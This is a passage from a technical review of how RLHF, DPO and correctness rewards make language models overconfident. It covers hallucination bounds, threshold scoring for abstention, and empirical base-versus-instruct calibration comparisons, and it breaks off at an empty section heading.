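Reinforcement learning replaces the log score with a reward, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checked answers, though it doesn't rule calibration out. A small example shows the best policy under a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

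Suppose a model can't tell the questions in some set apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the other 40%. The base model gives A in 60% of its samples, so its internal confidence in A is calibrated. If training changes the probability of A to π, the expected reward is

0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

This is a straight line, so the best choice is at one end, as it was for the absolute error. The model should always answer A. Its accuracy per sample rises from 52% to 60% without it learning anything new about the questions, but its samples now agree completely on answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

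The same problem affects every reward that depends only on the reply the model produces, including the predicted human preferences used in RLHF. The expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the replies, so always choosing the highest-reward reply gives an expected reward at least as high as mixing several.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of answer y, π(y) for the new one and r(y) for the expected reward. The model then maximizes

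Σ π(y)r(y) − b Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original models, and b sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

b log Z − b Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π*(y)]

The first term is fixed, and the remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π*, the original probabilities multiplied by exp(expected reward ÷ b) and rescaled to sum to 1.

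In the example, the original odds of A to B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. With a penalty of b = 0.1, training multiplies them by exp((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1) = e², or about 7.4. The new odds are about 11 to 1, so the probability of A is about 92%. A stronger penalty of b = 1 would give about 65%, and a weaker one of b = 0.05 would give about 99%.

Like the adjustment in the calibration theorem, this change multiplies probabilities by an exponential factor. Pretraining favors the change only while it brings confidence closer to accuracy, but a reward for correctness favors it whenever A is right more often than B, even if the model is already overconfident in A.

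### Whether recalibration can undo the damage

Temperature scaling, a common repair for miscalibration, divides a model's log-odds by one number, the temperature. The table shows its effect on three sets of two-answer questions like the one above, all with b = 0.1. Confidence equaled accuracy in each set before training.

| Accuracy of answer A | Confidence after training | Temperature needed to restore it | Confidence at temperature 5 |
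|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 5.9 | 61.8% |
| 80% | 99.94% | 5.3 | 81.4% |
| 95% | 99.999% | 4.1 | 91.6% |

No single temperature restores calibration exactly, because training adds (2c − 1)/b to the log-odds of an answer with original confidence c, while temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a constant. A temperature of 5 still gives far better calibration than no temperature scaling, though it leaves the model slightly overconfident on the harder sets and underconfident on the easiest.

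Training preserves the order of the three confidences, so a more flexible relabeling of the token probabilities could restore the original values exactly. Repeated sampling would work less well because, after training, agreement among samples barely distinguishes the 80% set from the 95% set. For a question in the 80% set, 20 samples would all agree about 99% of the time, and the result for the 95% set would be almost identical. If b were zero, the best policy would put all three confidences at 100%, and the token probabilities would no longer distinguish the sets either.

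These calculations describe the best possible policy. Actual training may stop well before reaching that policy, and may also affect how the model answers questions outside the training set.

A correctness-only reward does not change a model's stated confidence in a given answer. It gives "15 June" and "maybe 15 June" the same score, so the formula for π* leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged, even if the original wording was overconfident or underconfident. Preference training can change that ratio directly. If human raters favor the unhedged reply enough to raise its predicted score by 0.1, and b is 0.1, its odds against the hedged reply rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that used the two equally often would then leave out the hedge 73% of the time.

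### Why calibrated base models make errors

A base model that matches its training text well will state some falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) imagine training data with no errors. Each document has at most one arbitrary fact, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, and no one could infer a missing fact from the others.

New documents will contain facts that were absent from the training data, so a good predictor must assign them some probability. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of that probability. If 200 of 1,000 training documents mention a fact found in no other document, roughly 20% of future documents will mention a new one. A model that matches this rate produces unseen statements about 20% of the time. The training data doesn't show which of these statements are true, and far more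 false statements are possible than true ones, so nearly all of them are false.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with at least 99% probability over the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually small. The bound requires that no unseen statement be much more plausible than the others. It doesn't predict errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of published papers, which tend to appear many times.

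Kalai and Vempala use "miscalibration" in an unusual sense. They group statements by how likely the model is to generate them and compare that likelihood with how often such statements occur in real text. Their measure doesn't use stated confidence or check whether an answer is right.

Kalai and colleagues generalized the result in their 2025 paper to include questions and replies of "I don't know", which they count as valid. They updated it in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The idea is to use the language model to classify texts as valid or erroneous. If there are E possible errors, the classifier accepts any text to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Without questions, the theorem is

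error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid texts. Researchers would measure the misclassification rate on an equal mix of real text and random errors. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cutoff and how often those texts occur in real data.

The proof deals separately with texts above and below the cutoff. Each error that the classifier wrongly accepts adds 1/(2E) to the misclassification rate, but the model generates it with probability more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid text, some real text lies below the cutoff, and the model's output must fall there equally often, to within δ. Each valid text there has probability at most 1/E, so valid texts make up at most V/E of that output and the rest is errors.

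Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates. Suppose 20% of a billion training examples give a birthday that appears only once. Under the version of the theorem for arbitrary facts, the error rate is then at least about 19% minus δ. A base model that made no errors on these questions would therefore have a δ of at least about 19%.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the cutoff by a common factor changes the cross-entropy with an initial slope equal in size to δ. Unless δ is zero, some such rescaling would lower the cross-entropy, so a model with no easy improvements left has a small δ and makes errors.

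### Does a truthful model have to be miscalibrated?

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues infer that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". This follows if calibration means a small δ, but not if it means agreement between confidence and accuracy.

Suppose the training text always gives the correct birthday, and a model knows 80% of the birthdays it is asked about and says "I don't know" to the rest. The model assigns a probability of 1 to each of its replies, so all its output is above the cutoff. The training text is above the cutoff only for the 80% of questions where the model knows the date, so δ is 20% and the model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. But every date it gives is right, and it gives each with full confidence, so its ECE is zero. In this case δ only measures how much more often the model abstains than the training text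 does.

The 2025 paper gives a similar example of a program that could look up answers in a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise reply "I don't know". Such a program would never hallucinate. In OpenAI's summary of that paper, Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

A model can also reconcile the two goals by stating its confidence. If asked for an unknown birthday, it could name a date and add that the chance of being right is about 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues consider this wording unnatural. Such replies are rare in real text, so δ would again be large, but the stated confidence would be accurate. Grading would also have to count a properly hedged guess as valid, since the date would usually be wrong.

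The theorem rules out only a model that both closely matches the statistics of text, including facts that appear just once, and never makes an error. It does not imply that making a model more truthful has to damage its calibration.

It is also a weak explanation for overconfidence on multiple-choice tests. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training as an example of the pattern their model suggests, but they note that the plots measure a different type of calibration. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one right option and no abstention, the 2026 paper proves an error bound without the miscalibration term δ, so greater miscalibration would not loosen it. The KL-penalty calculation explains the overconfidence more directly, because rewarding a model for its choice pushes probability toward the option it already favors.

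### How threshold scoring makes abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply when a model is rewarded only for correct answers. A developer can change that by subtracting points for errors.

Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − (1 − q)L. Setting L = t/(1 − t) gives

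q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

A threshold of zero is the correctness-only reward. The three-way reward in *TruthRL* has a threshold of 50%.

Kalai and colleagues describe an equivalent version that gives 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. The best decision is the same, but the differences between scores are smaller, which matters when training includes a KL penalty. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer, the threshold t is 75%, the KL penalty's coefficient b is 0.1, and the model answers half the time before training. The best policy then answers 0.25% of the time with a penalty of 3 for errors, and 18% of the time with a reward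 of 0.75 for abstaining. Switching from the abstention reward to the error penalty has the same effect as making the KL penalty four times weaker.

With a single threshold, a reader who sees an answer can infer that q was probably above t, but not whether it was 76% or 99%. When the model answers, the reward still favors always giving the most likely answer, so agreement among samples can become as inflated as under a correctness-only reward.

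Using many thresholds reveals more. Suppose each question states a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, and a model with confidence p answers whenever the threshold is below p. Let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a reward of t for abstaining, its average score is

py + (1 − p²)/2 = ½[1 + y − (p − y)²]

Apart from the constants, this equals one point for a right answer minus the Brier score, the combination Damani and colleagues used as a training reward. To maximize it, a model must choose the answer most likely to be right and act on its actual estimate of that probability.

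In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. A model has what they call behavioral calibration if it answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number or measuring token probabilities. If the instructions omit the threshold, generally no single imperfect model will be best for every penalty, because a model that guesses often enough for a lenient penalty will guess too often for a strict one.

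The 2026 paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a safeguard in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. In the same test, deducting one point per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

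When the prompts did state the rule, all four models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

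## Comparisons of released models before and after post-training

The theory suggests that a base model is roughly calibrated when it answers directly, and that reward training tends to push its probabilities toward certainty. The simplest way to check this is to give the same questions to a base model and its instruct model (the assistant the developer made from it).

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made an early comparison with two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The diagrams use the token probability of each option as the model's confidence in it. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

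Kadavath and colleagues found the same pattern at Anthropic a year earlier. Their largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter, even on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. A version trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. On a two-option question, that temperature lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 80% to 64%.

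Since one temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF had probably stretched the model's log-odds by a similar factor on each. This is the mildest kind of damage to internal confidence, because rescaling can recover the information. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could fix.

### Agreement among 50 samples

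Nakkiran and colleagues tested answers that models write in their own words, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. They ran over 650 evaluations on open base and instruct models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and measured confidence by the agreement among 50 sampled answers to each question. The questions came from two factual sets, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two mathematics sets, the school-level GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct.

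Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or in a full sentence. Model size made little difference to calibration: models with under a billion parameters got more questions wrong, but their sampled answers also varied more. Many of the instruct models were overconfident.

Reasoning before answering made the base models underconfident in mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give different wrong answers. The right answer wins the vote, but its share, which serves as the model's confidence, is only 60%. If most problems go like this, the winning answer is right nearly every time, at 60% confidence. The underconfidence applies only to the vote, since a single attempt still has a 60% chance of being right. Instruct models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident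 on OpenMathInstruct.

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that a base model's calibration depends on its being able to predict its own answers. To test this, they trained small add-ons to make that prediction on GSM8K, for five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer. Calibration was worst where the add-ons predicted badly, mainly when the models reasoned before answering.

They also compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, though a single lineage is weak evidence.

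### Errors made with near-certainty

An average calibration error doesn't show how often a model is wrong while appearing certain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted these cases in five pairs of open models. They used 22,267 questions, 9,758 of them from TriviaQA and the rest from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

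confidence = [p(token 1) × … × p(token n)]^(1/n)

They call a wrong answer a confident error if this figure is at least 95%. The arrows in the table point from the base model to the instruct model. The fourth column is calculated from their counts of right and wrong answers above 95%.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
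| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors increased by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of this increase came from a general rise in confidence, since right answers above 95% also increased, by a factor of about two to four. For someone who relies on every answer above 95%, accuracy at that level (fourth column) matters more. It was about 96% or 97% for the base models and between 74% and 89% for the instruct models.

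The geometric mean of the token probabilities is higher than the probability of a whole multi-token answer. For a two-token date with a probability of 40%, it is 63%. A model that is calibrated on whole answers could therefore look overconfident on this measure. But this can't explain the main result, because the base models had low ECE on the same measure.

Accuracy fell after post-training in all five pairs, so these comparisons don't cleanly test the effect of pushing a model toward truthful answers. The drop in accuracy doesn't explain the increase in confident errors, however. Mistral-7B made about 22% more errors overall after post-training, but 14 times as many confident ones. Some of the drop may come from the prompts, which included two worked examples for the base models and none for the instruct models.

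The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. In the paper's appendix, Mistral-7B's accuracy rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. No weighting of those numbers gives the reported drop from 52.3% to 41.6%. ECE rises steeply in both sets of results, so the calibration finding is more secure than the accuracy finding.

### The weights and the chat format

Instruct models normally receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. This format might cause the overconfidence by itself. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving three instruct models questions without the markers.

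| Model | Base | Instruct, chat format | Instruct, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

(The counts are confident errors, and they differ somewhat from those in the main comparison.)

Without the chat format, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this. Only 51% of Mistral-7B's extra confident errors remained without the chat format, 34% of Qwen3-8B's and 15% of LLaMA-3-8B's. The comparison is also inexact, because the base models' prompt included an instruction and two examples that the instruct models' bare prompt lacked.

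A better-controlled test suggests that the change in weights does worsen calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models and their instruct versions with the same MMLU prompt, then retested the instruct versions in the chat format. Average ECE rose by 0.131 with the instruct weights and by another 0.027 with the chat format. The two results may differ because a count of errors made with over 95% confidence is very sensitive to small shifts near the cutoff.

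Accuracy rose in all six pairs. In the chat format, the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, rose from 49.5% to 58.1%, while its ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.421. Its confidence must have risen much more than its accuracy. The Brier score also got worse in every pair, so the loss of calibration outweighed any benefit from higher accuracy.

Stated confidence also became less calibrated after post-training, and it was worse to begin with. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models each of the four options in turn and asked how confident they were, as a percentage, that it was correct. Average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruct models in the chat format. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that always answered 100% would have an ECE of 0.75.

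### Which stage does the damage

Some developers release intermediate versions of their models. Huang and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented series built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, across three stages of post-training. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the differences between stages.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
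|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 852 | 13% |

Every stage of post-training added confident errors, and supervised fine-tuning quadrupled them. This seems to conflict with the Mistral-7B result of Nakkiran and colleagues. However, one group measured average token probability, while the other measured agreement among samples. The training data also differed, and the theory predicts only that supervised fine-tuning will calibrate a model to the example answers it is trained on.

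Huang and colleagues also tested a Mistral-7B lineage. The base model made 186 confident errors, compared with 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The drop to 13 is misleading because the fine-tuned model answered in sentences of around ten tokens, and harmless choices of wording kept its average confidence below the 95% cutoff. With a cutoff of 80%, the fine-tuned model made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. So supervised fine-tuning changed little in this lineage, as in the one that Nakkiran and colleagues tested.

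### The DPO margin argument

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of DPO with a short theorem. Let π₀ be the model before training and π the model during training. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, the margin Δ measures how far training has moved the two apart:

Δ = log[π(preferred) ÷ π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)]

The loss for the pair is −log σ(bΔ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and b is the strength of the KL penalty. Its slope as Δ increases is

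−b × σ(−bΔ)

This is negative for every finite Δ, so a larger margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin minimizes it. Huang and colleagues argue that if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact, training can widen the margin only by inflating the model's final outputs, which pushes the probability of its top answer toward 1.

The first half of the argument holds only when the data never contradict the preference. If raters prefer the first answer in 70% of similar pairs, and the training data include both verdicts, the loss is the log score for σ(bΔ) as a forecast of the verdict. It is lowest at σ(bΔ) = 0.7, which corresponds to a finite margin. In practice many pairs appear once, with one verdict, and only the shrinking slope and the end of training limit the margin.

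The second half has a gap, because the margin Δ also grows when the rejected answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer stays at 30% and the rejected one falls toward zero, Δ goes to infinity while the other 70% stays spread over other answers. The theorem also covers only the training pairs, which did not include the test questions. It gives a reason to suspect that DPO inflates confidence, but the evidence that it does so on new questions comes from the experiments.

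The remedy is to cap the margin. Huang and colleagues replace bΔ in the loss with the smaller of bΔ and

M = 3.8 × exp(−H ÷ log V)

where H is the original model's entropy over the first token of the answer and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. A pair stops affecting the training once bΔ reaches M. The cap is 3.8 if the original model was certain and about 1.4 if it gave every token the same probability, so uncertain questions get less room. At the average entropy of Mistral-7B's instruct model on the test questions, M is about 3.5, so the cap varies little in practice. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, the varying cap left 138 confident errors, a fixed cap 142 and ordinary DPO 153.

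In the main experiment they trained Mistral-7B's instruct model further on 3,000 preference pairs.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | ECE, DPO | ECE, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

After eight passes, the capped version made 35% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO, and its accuracy was 47.6% compared with 43.8%. But eight passes is a deliberate stress test, and after one pass the reduction was 2.4%. The model already made 1,615 confident errors before this training, so the cap mostly prevented new errors and removed few of the existing ones. ECE still rose with the cap, but more slowly.

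### What remains of the internal signal

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens technique, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see where in Mistral-7B the confidence forms. For confident errors, the scores of the top two tokens stayed within 0.3 of each other through roughly the first 85% of the layers. The gap then grew to more than 4 within three layers, which gives the top token odds of at least 55 to 1 over the second.

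Huang and colleagues describe overconfidence as emerging strictly in the late layers. But confident correct answers followed almost the same path through the layers, as did the base model's few confident errors. The researchers had selected all these answers because their final confidence was above 95%, so a late rise was to be expected in each group and isn't evidence of what post-training changed. Their appendix also reports that the instruct model's entropy was already far below the base model's at layer 16 of 32, which suggests that some of the change happens earlier.

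Other tests checked whether any signal could still separate the instruct models' confident errors from their confident right answers. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers per question, and for 68% of the confident errors the models kept giving the same false answer. Agreement among samples could not separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. The entropy of the final token probabilities did better, at 0.69 and 0.73.

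Probes on the activations did better still. In Mistral-7B after ten passes of DPO, probes on the middle and late layers had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.80, about the same as in the comparison model without that training. Some of this performance may come from recognizing PopQA's obscure subjects, where confident errors were more common. Still, the activations seem to keep information about correctness that agreement among samples no longer reflects.

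That information is hard to use without retraining. Huang and colleagues tried five fixes that act while the model answers: a prompt that invites "I do not know", a second turn in which the model reviews its answer, a vote among sampled answers, a decoding method called DoLa that contrasts late layers with earlier ones, and a cutoff on entropy. When each fix had to keep at least 97% of the confident right answers, none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors.

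The rule is strict, and some fixes had large effects when it was relaxed. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt inviting "I do not know" removed 75% of the confident errors and kept 65% of the confident right answers, a tradeoff a medical user might accept. Treated as a two-level confidence score, this gives an AUROC of about 0.70 on answers that the token probabilities had nearly all marked as certain. On one Tülu 3 model, by contrast, the review turn removed 99.5% of the errors but also 98% of the right answers, which is close to refusing everything.

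### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format also affects how confident a model is in an answer it is asked to rate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same MMLU answer in either the assistant's previous message or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be right. All six models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, a proprietary model, showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points.

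They call this an ownership bias, but in the MMLU test the models hadn't chosen the answers. The researchers inserted each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn. The effect therefore comes from how the prompt presents an answer, and a slight change of wording, from "the answer" to "your answer", may contribute. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options.

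Users can therefore improve calibration simply by pasting the model's answer into a new user message and asking for the confidence there. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 for P(True), 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The models were still inconsistent, however. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

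Much of this improvement could come from a general drop in confidence. In a test where three quarters of the answers are wrong, an overconfident model's ECE falls whenever its confidence falls, even if its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw no clear distinction between the confidence distributions for right and wrong answers in either arrangement.

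### Mixing the old weights with the new

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, interpolated between base and instruct weights to see whether a model in between could keep some of the base model's calibration and some of the gains from post-training. This method needs no further training. They first measured the calibration of seven pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of MMLU. ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the instruct models.

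The table gives their results for mixtures of Gemma-3-12B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. A higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

| Instruct share | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
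| 100% | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The equal mixture was more accurate than either parent. Its ECE was close to the midpoint between theirs, so the base weights restored calibration roughly in proportion to their share, but the model was still badly overconfident. Instruction following also fell by 30 points, and the safety score dropped to the base model's level. Even a 10% share of base weights lowered the ToxiGen score by 28 points.

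Some mixtures did better. With 90% instruct weights, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.074 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 0.198 for the pure instruct model, and its accuracy was slightly higher. Hu and colleagues prefer merging to temperature scaling because a temperature can't improve accuracy and needs labeled examples for each task. But a temperature applied only when reading off the confidence doesn't affect the model's safety training or instruction following, so it is the safer first thing to try for someone who only wants usable probabilities.

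### What a released pair cannot isolate

The three groups that report ECE for individual pairs made 18 comparisons in total, with a few models appearing twice. ECE rose in all 18. Accuracy rose in nine and fell in nine, going by the main results of Huang and colleagues. Calibration therefore got worse whether or not accuracy improved, so greater accuracy is unlikely to be the cause.

It is unclear which of these models became more truthful. Post-training raised Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on MMLU but lowered it on MMLU-Pro. It also raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU but lowered it on the factual questions in *The Alignment Paradox*.

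Developers also use post-training to make a model follow instructions, refuse harmful requests, adopt a certain tone and write at a certain length, all in the same run. Any of these goals could raise the probability of the top answer. For example, a model that has learned to open its replies in one standard way will have sharper token probabilities for that reason alone. The staged releases narrow down the possible causes, but each stage introduces both new data and a new objective, so the jump after DPO in Tülu 3 could come from the loss function, the raters' preferences or the style of the preferred answers. Separating these causes requires training runs that start from the same model and differ only in the reward.

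## Experiments that reward correct or preferred answers

A training experiment can isolate the effect of a reward by starting several runs from the same model and changing little besides the reward. Several groups have done this, and some of their results are weaker than they appear in the abstracts.

### Reward models favor confident wording

In RLHF, a language model learns from a reward model's scores, so it also learns any bias in them. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better. They appended random confidence scores to copies of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the otherwise identical low-confidence one, even when the answer was the worse one in its pair.

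They then trained Llama3-8B, a small Meta model, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. In the ordinary run, they never asked the model for its confidence. In another run, they kept the same reward model but asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10 in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

Leng and colleagues also tried two corrections. PPO-M trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

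reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score for the answer with its confidence removed, m is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Neither correction requires knowing which answers are right. The table gives results for stated confidence when the model answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Llama3-8B | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
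|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO, asked for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.486 |

Ordinary PPO had mixed effects on calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments, although they write that it makes calibration worse. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of test and prompting style. When Mistral-7B answered directly, ECE rose on five of six tests, each time by less than 0.02.

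The run that asked for confidence gives much clearer evidence of harm. Its ECE was higher than ordinary PPO's in 9 of the 12 Llama3-8B combinations. With direct answers, its AUROC was between 0.497 and 0.525 on all six tests, so its stated confidence was nearly useless for finding errors. The reward model's bias seems to harm calibration most when the model states a confidence during training and the reward model can score it.

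The corrections lowered ECE and mostly kept the accuracy gained from PPO, but they improved discrimination much less. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 while AUROC stayed at 0.58, which suggests that the model mainly lowered its confidence on all answers. The formula gives little reason to expect better discrimination because, like the absolute error, it is linear in the stated confidence. It therefore favors 100% for answers that the model expects to score above average and 0% for the rest.

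### Preference training and multiple-choice answers

Preference training can also affect the probabilities a model assigns to answer options, even though no reward model scores them. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute this to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a collapsed model favors it by far more than 70 to 30. They argue that the same effect carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

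Their experiments are mostly about repairing the damage. They took four models that had been through RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned each on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct options as targets. ECE fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, and accuracy rose by one to four points. In direct comparisons of chat replies, the fine-tuned models did roughly as well as the originals or better.

Xiao and colleagues call the method calibration-aware, but adding an explicit calibration term made little difference. Ordinary cross-entropy training on correct answers produced the improvement in calibration, as the theory of proper scores predicts. This means that preference training had left enough information in these models for brief further training to restore their calibration.

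A more aggressive version, which also trained on the text of the questions, raised Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B's accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. The gentler version reached 64.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.024. Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to an accuracy threshold above which perfect calibration is impossible. If perfect calibration means zero ECE for the chosen option, the threshold can't be a general limit, because a model can achieve that by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. The result is better read as describing the solutions that this kind of fine-tuning finds.

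Temperature scaling was a strong but unreliable competitor. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the calibration data, it lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.022 for Vicuna-7B but only from 0.133 to 0.116 for Olmo2-7B. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, therefore builds the adjustment into training. Its method spreads out the model's probabilities by raising the entropy of its predictions, while requiring the model to still fit the correct answers. Without that requirement, raising entropy would eventually make the model underconfident.

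### Rewarding only correct answers

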